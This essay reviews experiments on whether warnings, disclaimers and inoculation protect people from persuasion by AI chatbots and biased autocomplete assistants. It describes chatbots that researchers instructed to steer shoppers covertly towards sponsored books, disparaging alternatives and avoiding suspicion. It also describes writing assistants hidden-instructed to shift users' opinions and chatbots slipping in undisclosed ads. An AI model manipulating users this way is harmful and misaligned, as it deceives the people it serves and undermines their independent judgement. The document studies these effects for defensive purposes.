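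Misleading warnings could also turn people against honest chatbots. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements about Altman, but chose them so that the same company seemed to favour Democrats in one version and Republicans in the other. Both versions made people more likely to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and the reduction in persuasion did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats. A campaign could use the same method to discredit a chatbot that was correcting the campaign's false claims.

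## Has inoculation worked against AI sources?

Rebutting some of a chatbot's arguments in advance might protect people better than a warning does, but no trial published by early December 2026 appears to have given people such rebuttals before they talked with a chatbot that argued the other side. Researchers have instead tried discrediting AI as a source, using AI to deliver inoculations against written misinformation, and teaching people about manipulative techniques before they used a manipulative chatbot.

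### Discrediting AI in advance

Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested whether people rely less on a misleading article by ChatGPT if they first learn why AI text can be wrong (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, 2025). In their first experiment, most of the 603 American participants read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The byline named either ChatGPT or an invented human author. A control group read about a retiring radio host instead.

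Before the article, some participants read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up biases from their training data and sometimes produce false claims. Others saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Everyone then did a one-minute word puzzle, rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics, and answered questions about their trust in AI-generated information.

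The passage lowered trust in AI by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, but people relied on the article almost as much as before. Based on the published test results, the passage and the disclaimer each seem to have reduced the article's effect by only about a tenth, which could easily be due to chance. Naming ChatGPT rather than a human in the byline also made no significant difference.

For the second experiment, with another 620 Americans, the researchers made both the article and the passage stronger. They asked ChatGPT for false or misleading arguments and chose the seven that people in a pilot study found most persuasive. One argument cited an invented professor who had supposedly shown that tax incentives for technology startups increased innovation and patent filings by 30 per cent. The new passage was 301 words long and warned that AI tools can invent statistics, quotes and studies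 and attribute them to fake experts.

Some participants read a 77-word correction after the article. It said fact-checking had found some of the arguments misleading, and that critics say trickle-down policies mostly benefit the wealthy and create few jobs. Another group read both the passage and the correction. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published test results, assuming equal group sizes.

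| Treatment | Share of the article's effect removed | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Passage discrediting AI, before the article | 30% | No (p = 0.071) |
| Correction, after the article | 43% | Yes (p = 0.008) |
| Both | 76% | Yes (p < 0.001) |

Spearing and colleagues' results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that the correction worked, that discrediting AI did not work by itself, and that only the combination eliminated the article's influence. The correction reduced reliance on the article by 0.36 standard deviations and the passage discrediting AI reduced it by 0.25, but the difference was not significant. The data are compatible both with the passage having no effect and with it removing about 60 per cent of the article's influence. Among people who received both treatments, about a quarter of the influence remained, which was not statistically distinguishable from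 zero.

Together, the passage and the correction removed about as much as the sum of their separate effects, so there is little sign that either depended on the other. The researchers nevertheless suggest that the passage may have needed the correction to work.

### A warning without rebuttals

Spearing and colleagues call their passage an inoculation, but it was closer to a detailed warning about AI. It didn't rebut any argument for trickle-down economics, so it is a weak test of refutational preemption. McGuire's defence of annual check-ups, by contrast, named particular objections and answered them. Spearing's participants learned that AI can invent experts, but even those who remembered this could not tell from the article whether the professor in it existed.

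They probably had few objections of their own, either, because the researchers had deliberately chosen a topic that people had heard of but did not know in detail. The researchers think this may explain why the passage had so little effect. They suggest that discrediting a source works best on people with moderate knowledge, who know enough to find flaws in an argument once something makes them suspicious, while experts would reject a bad argument anyway.

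A better test would have given some participants the correction before the article. The correction's criticisms of trickle-down economics were the closest thing in the experiment to a rebuttal, but everyone who saw them had already read the article. The correction may therefore have done somewhat better because of its content rather than its timing. In McGuire's experiment, rebuttals worked equally well before and after an attack.

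The experiments also didn't include an accurate article about trickle-down economics, so they cannot show whether discrediting AI would make people reject accurate information from it too.

### Using AI to deliver the inoculation

Writing rebuttals for every topic takes work, and AI could do much of it. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* with 5,432 registered voters shortly before the 2024 American presidential election. GPT-4o rebutted rumours about either illegal voting or inaccurate voter rolls, usually in a scripted chat, though about one in ten participants read an article instead. A control group received AI-generated material on other subjects. Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumours, such as the claim that thousands of non-citizens had voted in Nevada.

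On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumours rose by about 0.19 points in the control group and fell by about 0.13 among people who had received the rebuttals. The difference of 0.32 points is small, but the rebuttals more than cancelled out the effect of the articles. After the election, the difference was still 0.20 points. The rebuttals also raised confidence in the national election by 0.16 points, but this effect was no longer detectable after the election.

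The rebuttals also reduced belief in rumours on the same topic that they hadn't covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election. Linegar and colleagues see this as a sign of broader resistance. But participants had not read any articles promoting those other rumours, so the result doesn't show that they could resist a persuasive case that nobody had rebutted for them. They may have concluded that election rumours are generally unreliable, which is still useful.

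Some participants also believed the rumours from the start. Republicans began with an average belief of 7.0, compared with about 2.5 for Democrats. For many Republicans, the treatment was therefore an attempt to change an existing belief, whereas McGuire's inoculations protected existing beliefs.

There was no clear difference between the chatbot and the article, but too few people read the article to detect a small one. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, looked more closely at whether conversation helps. Their 61 participants each completed four lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. They prepared differently for each lesson:

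- reading an essay that supported the accurate view
- writing rebuttals of four misconceptions
- debating the misconceptions with a chatbot called Forty, which defended them at first and then guided the participant to disprove them
- no preparation

They then read a convincing essay full of misinformation. On a 15-point scale, their certainty about the accurate view fell by 2.18 points with no preparation, 1.80 if they had prepared by reading, 1.62 by writing and only 0.50 by talking with Forty.

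The study does not establish that practising with a chatbot protects people better than reading an essay, because the chatbot's apparently large advantage depends on the analysis. The overall test found no significant difference between the four conditions. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and topics estimated the chatbot's benefit at 0.32 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 1.1. The comparison also starts after the preparation. Measured from the beginning of the lesson, certainty fell more with the chatbot (1.35 points) than with the reading (0.54 points).

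In both experiments, people prepared with help from AI and then read a fixed text. Neither experiment tested whether they could resist an AI that was trying to persuade them.

### Rebutting a chatbot that changes its arguments

Linegar and colleagues had given GPT-4o articles endorsing the rumours, so it could rebut the claims voters were about to read. Nobody knows in advance exactly which claims a persuasive chatbot will make. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that a chatbot can change its arguments from one reply to the next and adapt them to what the user has revealed.

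Suppose someone has read a rebuttal of the claim that rent control keeps homes cheap. When they use it against a chatbot that supports rent control, the chatbot, unlike a printed article, can dispute the rebuttal. It can also drop the claim and argue that rent control lets elderly tenants stay near their families. If the user has mentioned an elderly mother, that argument may persuade them more than the one they prepared for. The chatbot can also learn from each objection which arguments are failing.

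This problem is less serious if protection spreads beyond the arguments that were rebutted in advance. McGuire's 1961 experiment found no spread when the attack came immediately, but later evidence was more encouraging. Even so, resisting a fixed attack with new arguments is easier than resisting a chatbot that chooses its next argument based on the failure of the last one.

Rebuttals may still help, because public debates tend to reuse the same arguments, and an inoculation could cover the most common ones. It could also include supportive arguments, as McGuire's most broadly protective texts did. Debating a chatbot like Forty might prepare people better than reading, since Forty replies to what they say. But nobody has tested whether this practice helps people resist a chatbot that is really trying to change their minds.

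### Could people learn to spot selective emphasis?

Technique-based inoculation doesn't require predicting a persuader's arguments. A promising technique to teach is selective emphasis, which means presenting true facts that favour one side and leaving out the rest. A chatbot can do this with almost any argument, so people who have learned to recognise it could keep asking what evidence supports the other side. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned selective emphasis but gave no examples or practice, so it was not a test of training.

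In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested training in a wider range of techniques. They identified 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear or authority, in 214,646 fact-checked claims. Some of their 749 American participants learned about these strategies, practised spotting them in three claims, and read a reminder that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false. Everyone then used a seven-point scale to rate how believable they found true claims and AI-generated false ones.

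Overall, the training did not significantly widen the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims, but on unfamiliar topics the gap was 0.42 points larger than without training (interval 0.03 to 0.80). Belief in true claims was almost the same in every group. This suggests that knowing about techniques can help people when they have no facts to rely on, without necessarily making them doubt everything. But separating true claims from false ones is little help against selective emphasis, where every individual claim may be true.

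The closest trial to inoculation against a chatbot is *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), which briefed people on five manipulative patterns before they talked with GPT-4o. One was brand bias, which resembles selective emphasis. For example, the chatbot described one Paris hotel warmly and at length, but described a cheaper, better-rated one in a single plain sentence. The other patterns included flattery and false claims to human experience. Some participants also wrote their own example of a manipulative message.

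People with no briefing followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent for those who only had the briefing and 59.3 per cent for those who also did the writing exercise. Neither reduction was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but each group had only 30 people. Combining the two briefed groups gives a reduction of 12 percentage points, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 4 to 20. This is encouraging, although the researchers did not combine the groups in their own tests. Most participants never flagged a manipulative message, although they could do so throughout the conversation.

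Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave people a more active form of training in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. In an interactive tutorial, participants played a language model being trained. They predicted words, chose between answers, and saw how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A control group instead watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked with a GPT-4o chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no stated cause, or recommended certain hotels.

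The tutorial lowered the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42 per cent. If the chatbot would otherwise have persuaded half of the participants, it would have persuaded about 37 per cent of them after the tutorial. The interval is wide, from a 4 per cent to a 65 per cent reduction in the odds. The chatbot also succeeded less often when it was raising money for charity, so the tutorial may have made people harder to persuade even for a good cause.

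Both trials measured what people chose or paid, not whether they changed their minds about an issue. Turning down a hotel is also easier than assessing a policy argument, especially when a traveller can compare prices and ratings. Someone who notices that a chatbot is giving them only one side of the rent control debate still has to find the other. If they ask the same chatbot for it, they may get another selective answer.

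## Why did warnings fail with biased writing assistants?

People can see when a chatbot is recommending a hotel, but autocomplete suggestions appear as the next part of a sentence the user is already writing. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that this "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

When Naaman's team warned people about a biased writing assistant, the warning had no detectable effect. Most plausibly, the suggestions changed which arguments people thought about while writing, and the warning did not supply the ones they missed. But the warning may also have been too vague, and it could have had a modest benefit that the experiment was unable to detect.

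### The original experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest used an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good when helping about half of these writers, and bad when helping the rest.

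People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Each assistant also shifted writers' own opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of unassisted writers. According to AIhub, the team later found that biased assistants also swayed people on a second topic.

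Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner. That explains part of the slant in the posts, which was strongest among people who took less than 160 seconds. But the slant was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, and about a quarter of the people with an assistant accepted no suggestions.

Few people noticed the bias. Only 10 per cent of those whose assistant agreed with them thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose assistant disagreed with them. If people were influenced because they didn't know about the bias, telling them about it should have helped.

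### Testing a warning and a debriefing

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). They published the work in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers used GPT-4 this time and had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier. One suggestion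 was that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

People who received biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues found an effect of about the same size when they tested an open conversation about basic income. In the second experiment, people who wrote alone did not change their opinions. But the assistant's influence was hard to notice. About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking.

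In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that they expected these measures to help because similar ones had protected people against misinformation. Neither measure reduced the attitude shift.

The result also makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A warning about bias makes the study's purpose easier to guess, so people who wanted to seem independent would have reported smaller shifts.

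### Do people persuade themselves by writing?

The warnings may have failed because people come to believe what they write. In a 1954 experiment, Janis and King had students give short talks in favour of positions the researchers had chosen. The speakers generally changed their opinions more than the students who only listened. Psychologists call this self-persuasion. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three ways it might happen with autocomplete.

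People may feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe (cognitive dissonance) and change their belief to match. According to self-perception theory, they instead infer their opinion from what they have written, much as an observer would. A third possibility is biased scanning, in which arguments for one side come to mind more easily because the writer has just been thinking about them. Williams-Ceci notes that the experiments were not designed to show which explanation is right.

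People who read the AI's arguments as a list changed their attitudes less than people who received them as suggestions while writing. New information alone therefore can't explain the whole effect, which provides some support for self-persuasion. However, the list appeared only once, before people started writing, while suggestions kept appearing throughout, so repetition and timing might explain the difference just as well as writing does.

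The results for people who accepted none of the suggested text, about 30 per cent of those with an assistant, are harder to interpret. Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too, but Williams-Ceci says only that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could describe an average across everyone. Comparing them with everyone who wrote alone is also not a fair test, because people chose whether to accept suggestions, and in the 2023 experiment those who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer. If the attitudes of people who accepted nothing did shift, dissonance and self-perception could explain it only if their own sentences had also become more favourable to the AI's side.

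Both theories also suggest that a warning or debriefing should help. Someone who learns that a tool pushed them towards one side can attribute what they wrote to the tool, so they have less reason to feel uncomfortable about it or to treat it as evidence of what they believe.

But this works only if people blame the tool for what they wrote. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant. Most felt in full control because they could edit or reject any suggestion. One had moved away from a neutral position but was comfortable with that because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". A warned writer might likewise believe the tool is biased and still regard the finished text as their own opinion.

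Biased scanning explains the failure more simply. Telling someone that the suggestions were one-sided doesn't remind them of reasons to keep the death penalty after they've spent several minutes thinking about reasons to abolish it. This explanation also fits McGuire's finding that people recovered from an attack on their beliefs after reading rebuttals, which gave them arguments.

An older experiment suggests that people can be persuaded before they write anything. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, told 50 students they would have to write an essay in favour of either a general or a specialised college education. The choice of side was arbitrary, so nearly half expected to argue against their own view. The students judged ten arguments, five for each side, then gave their opinions, but never wrote the essays. On a scale from 0 to 20, where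 higher scores favoured specialised education, students who expected to argue for it averaged 12.0, and those who expected to argue for general education averaged 9.4.

The students' judgements of the arguments suggest why. Those who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted arguments for it and rejected arguments against it, while those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about equal numbers on both sides. Autocomplete leads people to consider whether an argument could be their own next sentence, although it doesn't assign them a side. That may make them more open to the argument than if an opponent presented it.

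### Do suggestions crowd out people's own ideas?

Warnings may also have failed because suggestions replace thoughts that writers would otherwise have had. Bhat and colleagues replayed each writing session during the interviews and asked people what they had been thinking. Many described pausing to plan a sentence and then finding one already on the screen. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing", one said. "I'm reading the sentence."

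People asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, not what they thought about the topic. They often accepted suggestions that didn't contradict their views, even if they would not have raised the point themselves. One person had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". An argument can be reasonable on its own and still contribute to a one-sided text.

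Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 of the writing sessions in the 2023 experiment. On average, suggestions were on screen for about 110 of the roughly 250 seconds people spent writing. Based on how often unassisted writers paused, suggestions would have been on their screens for only 72 seconds, so assisted writers probably spent about 40 extra seconds reading and judging them. On average, people with the assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only 7.5 per cent sooner.

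People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had roughly four times the odds of mentioning it in their post, and 65 per cent higher odds of writing about it in their own words. These figures probably overstate the influence of the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever people had started, so someone already writing about loneliness would see more suggestions about it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without one, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about staying connected.

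This explanation fits the *Science Advances* results well. Suggestions can affect even people who reject them, because reading and rejecting them interrupts their train of thought. A list read in advance doesn't interrupt people while they write. A warning may lead people to reject more suggestions, but they still have to read each one to decide. In the older forewarning experiments, too, warnings had no detectable effect when an unrelated task kept people from thinking about them.

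Bhat and colleagues studied what people wrote about, but did not test whether the people whose topics changed most also changed their minds most. Researchers could test for a link between lost ideas and changed opinions by asking some participants to list their own arguments before the assistant starts making suggestions. If the assistant changes opinions mainly by crowding out people's own ideas, these participants' attitudes should shift less than those of the other participants.

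### Is there no opposing message to argue with?

Warnings about open persuasion work partly by encouraging people to object. Objecting may be harder with autocomplete, because people would have to disagree with their own draft.

But some people do resist the suggestions. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed disliked social media, noticed that the suggestions were all positive, and wrote a more negative post in response. Another said a suggestion made them want to "push back". In the 2023 experiment, people were three times as likely to notice the slant when it went against their own view.

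A warning may therefore be most useful to people who disagree with the suggestions. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against each participant's initial opinion, so people who had seen a warning had an opposing argument to resist. The writing assistants favoured the same side for every user. Many users would have agreed with that side or had no firm opinion, so they could have seen a biased suggestion as simply a well-written sentence.

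The Cornell experiments can't show how much this matters, because the researchers tested the list of arguments in one experiment and the warnings in the other. Researchers could learn more by giving the same warning before a list and before autocomplete. If the warning protected only the people who read the list, something about writing with suggestions would be making it ineffective.

### Was the warning too weak?

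The failure may have more to do with the warning than with autocomplete. News reports differ on what the warning was about. Naaman told Scientific American that the team had warned people to be careful because the AI would be biased, but the article also calls it a warning about possible misinformation. Science News compares it to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

None of these descriptions mentions which side the assistant would favour. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a reminder that no AI is perfectly neutral had no detectable effect, while warnings that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party reduced persuasion by about a quarter. Naming the side did not clearly improve Orchinik and Rand's warning, but their chatbot's side was clear as soon as it started arguing. Autocomplete users have to infer the direction of the bias from scattered phrases, so naming it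 could matter more to them.

More specific information can at least change how people use a writing tool. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote about everyday subjects, such as a favourite food or holiday, with suggestions from GPT-4o. Before writing, some saw charts of the AI's supposed values, including the importance of family and religion. The AI's share of their essays was 24 per cent, compared with 36 per cent among people who saw no charts.

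This result is encouraging but uncertain. The statistical test treated each person's two essays as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more reliable than it is. Two other versions, in which people first answered questions about their own values, did not significantly reduce reliance. The researchers also did not measure people's opinions on their essay topics, which might shift even if people accept less of the AI's text. Most suggestions were neutral towards the values in the charts, so people may have become warier of the AI in general without learning to spot its bias.

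The warning may also have come too early. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need warnings "in the moment, alongside the biased suggestions". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept a short version of their successful intent warning on screen throughout the conversation. With autocomplete, someone might read an early warning, find the first few suggestions sensible and decide that the warning doesn't apply.

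Comparing how warned and unwarned writers rated the suggestions would help explain why the warnings failed. If warned writers were just as likely to call the suggestions balanced, the warning did not make them suspicious. If they recognised the bias but their attitudes shifted just as much, suspicion was not enough to protect them. The second result would fit the general point that people can correct for a bias only if they know its direction and roughly how strongly it has affected them.

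### Could the study have missed a benefit?

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that neither the warning nor the debriefing "made any dent" in the shift, which suggests that the measured differences were small. But she also said that telling people about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" the influence, which is a weaker claim and is consistent with a modest benefit.

By a rough calculation, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the warning. Suppose the 1,097 participants were split equally into four groups: writing alone, using the assistant without a warning, using it after a warning, and using it before a debriefing. Suppose also that attitudes had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, that people's earlier answers accounted for half of the variation, and that the assistant shifted attitudes by 0.45 points. The experiment would then have had almost a 90 per cent chance of detecting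 a warning that halved the shift, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting one that reduced it by a quarter.

Under these assumptions, the warning was probably less effective than the best chatbot warnings, which removed about half of the influence, but it could have been as effective as DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings. An equivalence test would show whether the data rule out a benefit of that size.

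### How far do the results apply?

The researchers built these assistants to be biased. In the 2023 experiment, judges found that 86 per cent of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary assistant would probably favour one side less consistently, although a company could give it similar instructions.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier German-language study in which researchers found no significant gender bias in either an AI assistant's suggestions or the texts students wrote with it. The paper attributes the lack of bias in the students' texts to the assistant having no measurable bias to transfer. The Cornell results therefore show what a strongly biased assistant can do, but they don't measure how much today's writing tools are changing people's opinions.

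The researchers also measured attitudes soon after a single writing task. The shift may fade within days, or it may grow with daily use of the same assistant. Warnings could work differently over time. A person who sees many suggestions may eventually notice that they favour one side, especially after a warning, but may also come to trust the tool and read less carefully. Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed grew more trusting within a single session, and one of them began accepting sentences without reading them to the end.

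### Disclaimers that describe the distortion

Ordinary writing tools can also misrepresent people's opinions when nobody has told them to favour a side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from each person's notes, full paragraph or rating of the proposal, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

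Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written. They rated the writers of the AI-assisted versions as 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100. Most writers said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Even so, they preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per cent of cases and edited it in only 23 per cent.

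Röttger and colleagues suspected that people might not know about the distortion, so they repeated the task with 669 new writers and added disclaimers. One version listed unwelcome effects, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Another said that AI makes writing clearer and more relevant, and a third listed both kinds. Writers had to acknowledge the disclaimer before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing which paragraph they preferred.

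None of the disclaimers made a significant difference. Without one, people edited 23.1 per cent of the AI's paragraphs and preferred 57.8 per cent of them to their own. The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people choose the AI's text. But each disclaimer group had only 154 to 185 people. Even if we treat each person's three choices as independent, the margin of error for the difference in preference is about 6 percentage points, so the disclaimers may have had a small effect.

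These disclaimers were more specific than a general warning about AI, and people saw them just before deciding. Their failure makes it less likely that better timing alone would have made the Cornell warning work. The evidence is only indirect, though, because Röttger and colleagues measured whether people edited and chose the AI's text, not whether their own political opinions changed.

People may also have believed the disclaimer without thinking it applied to their paragraph. In the first experiment, just over half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written. A statement about what AI "tends" to do gives them little reason to change that judgement. A more demanding test would highlight the sentences that make a person's opinion sound more extreme and show them beside what the person originally wrote.

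## Do warnings help when a chatbot steers people covertly?

Shoppers who use a chatbot know that it is recommending things to them, but they can't see whose interests the recommendations serve. Salvi and colleagues warned shoppers that a chatbot would promote some titles, and they labelled those titles. This reduced the chatbot's influence by only about 14 per cent, and the true reduction could be zero. By contrast, a short warning from Orchinik and Rand removed about half the influence of a chatbot that argued openly.

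In two large experiments from 2026, however, chatbots that tried not to arouse suspicion persuaded people much less than chatbots that pushed hard.

### Five ways to sell a book

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

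The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the titles to be sponsored, so on average these suited people no better than the others. The search engine and the simplest version of the chatbot just put sponsored titles first. The other three versions had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored titles. One of these came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another also had instructions to be subtle and avoid suspicion.

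Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which titles it favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of named titles that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Shopping tool | Chose a sponsored title | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored titles first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
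| Chatbot, sponsored titles first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtly persuasive chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did. The five models followed that instruction about equally well.

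Few people noticed the steering, but those who did were usually right about which titles were being promoted. With the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, 80 per cent of the titles they named were sponsored. Most people therefore missed the steering because they never suspected it, so a warning ought to help.

### How much did the warning remove?

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored title 20 per cent of the time. The persuasive chatbot raised this by 41.2 percentage points without a warning and by 35.5 points with the warning and labels. The share of its influence that they removed is therefore

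(41.2 − 35.5) ÷ 41.2 = 14 per cent

The published standard errors give a 95 per cent interval from about −2 to 29 per cent. A better baseline might be the chatbot that only put sponsored titles first, since a shop could do that without persuading anyone. Against that baseline, the reduction is 17 per cent.

Given these results, the warning and labels are unlikely to have halved the chatbot's influence, but they could still have reduced it by about a quarter, as the partisan warnings about ChatGPT did. Salvi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

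Another flaw in the comparison is that the researchers did not randomly assign people from the same pool to the two chatbots. They tested the unlabelled chatbot in a January 2026 study and the labelled one in a second study in February. The participants were probably similar, because both studies used the same website, recruitment service and screening questions. The results also cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the labels, because everyone in the labelled group received both.

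### What a "Sponsored" label leaves out

To find out how the chatbots had persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues used three other AI models to classify the descriptions of each book. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored title in glowing terms, and were much more likely to link sponsored titles to the reader's tastes. Descriptions of unsponsored titles were 55 percentage points more likely to include caveats or discouraging remarks, and 42 points more likely to be flat and give no reason to read the book.

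How a chatbot treated the unsponsored books best predicted whether someone chose the sponsored one. Discouraging remarks about the unsponsored books were most strongly associated with that choice, followed by flat descriptions. These associations don't prove that the tactics caused the choice, because the chatbots selected them during each conversation and may have adapted them to people who were already easier to persuade.

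If these tactics did matter, they help explain why the labels achieved so little. A label gives shoppers a reason to doubt the praise for one book, but not to wonder why the other four sound dull. A shopper might discount the praise and still prefer the sponsored title, because the chatbot has made the alternatives look worse. To correct for this, they would have to realise that the unlabelled descriptions also serve the sponsor.

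The labels also did not make the chatbots more even-handed. With labels, the chatbots used almost the same tactics as without them, but sometimes also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored but did not consider this when judging the chatbot's advice. This could explain why the detection score reached only 35.1 per cent even with the warning and labels. But the score is hard to interpret because the survey asked about bias, not about the labels. Some people may have seen the labels but not counted openly declared promotion as bias.

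Others may not have minded. The catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books, and the chatbot searched it for titles that matched each request, so a sponsored book could be a good choice. People in every group were about equally confident that their book suited them. A label might have more effect on someone choosing a pension or a medical treatment, where bad advice could do them serious harm.

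People also paid little attention to a disclosure in an earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024). The 179 participants used a website that resembled ChatGPT and believed the study was about the chatbot's personality. For some of them, the chatbot worked advertisements into its answers. Most of these people noticed the products or brands but did not necessarily recognise them as advertising. Some groups were shown a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that led to an explanation, but only four of the 58 people in those groups clicked it.

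The disclosure lowered people's trust in the chatbot, and they said they were less inclined to follow its suggestions. But the experiment didn't measure what they bought, and ratings of trust and intention often fall without much change in what people do.

A warning might help more if it included advice on how to respond. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a user request for a table, about 30 tokens (pieces of words) long, removed the bias towards sponsored products in all 12 language models tested. A table makes it harder to praise one product at length and dismiss another in a few words. However, the study tested only how models respond, so it doesn't show how many shoppers would think to make the request or follow advice to do so.

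### What people did after the debriefing

Before the debriefing, Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of their book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers take this as evidence that the chatbots had created a real desire for the sponsored titles. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and most people gave theirs up for $1, so many probably didn't care much which one they had chosen.

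The researchers then told participants the experiment's purpose and which titles were sponsored, and repeated the offer. The share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points with each of the three persuasive chatbots. It fell by 1.2 points with the search engine, a drop that could be due to chance.

Only a minority had kept their book in the first place, so the five-point change is larger as a share of that group. After learning how the unlabelled persuasive chatbot had steered them, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book took the money instead, or about one in six, but most still wanted their book. Five people switched the other way.

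The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, so they probably learned something new from the debriefing, perhaps that the chatbot had been trying to manipulate them and was not just displaying paid listings. Salvi and colleagues see this as support for their suggestion that people noticed the labels but did not recognise the advice as persuasion.

Even so, the debriefing was a poor remedy. People could exchange their book for a dollar but not for another book, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have picked a different title if they could have chosen again.

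### Hiding the sales pitch makes it weaker

When the chatbot was told to be subtle, people chose sponsored titles 20.7 points more often than chance, half the effect of the unlabelled chatbot that pushed hard. The average detection score also fell by about half, from 17.9 to 9.5 per cent. People were not significantly more likely to report bias than when the chatbot did not try to persuade them.

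The subtle chatbot was weaker largely because it treated the books more equally. The hard-selling chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored titles than about the others, while the subtle one wrote 29 more. The hard-selling chatbot also gave flat descriptions to unsponsored titles more often than to sponsored ones, by 42 percentage points, compared with 8 for the subtle one. In a statistical model, such differences accounted for more than 90 per cent of the gap in persuasion between the two chatbots, although this too is only an association.

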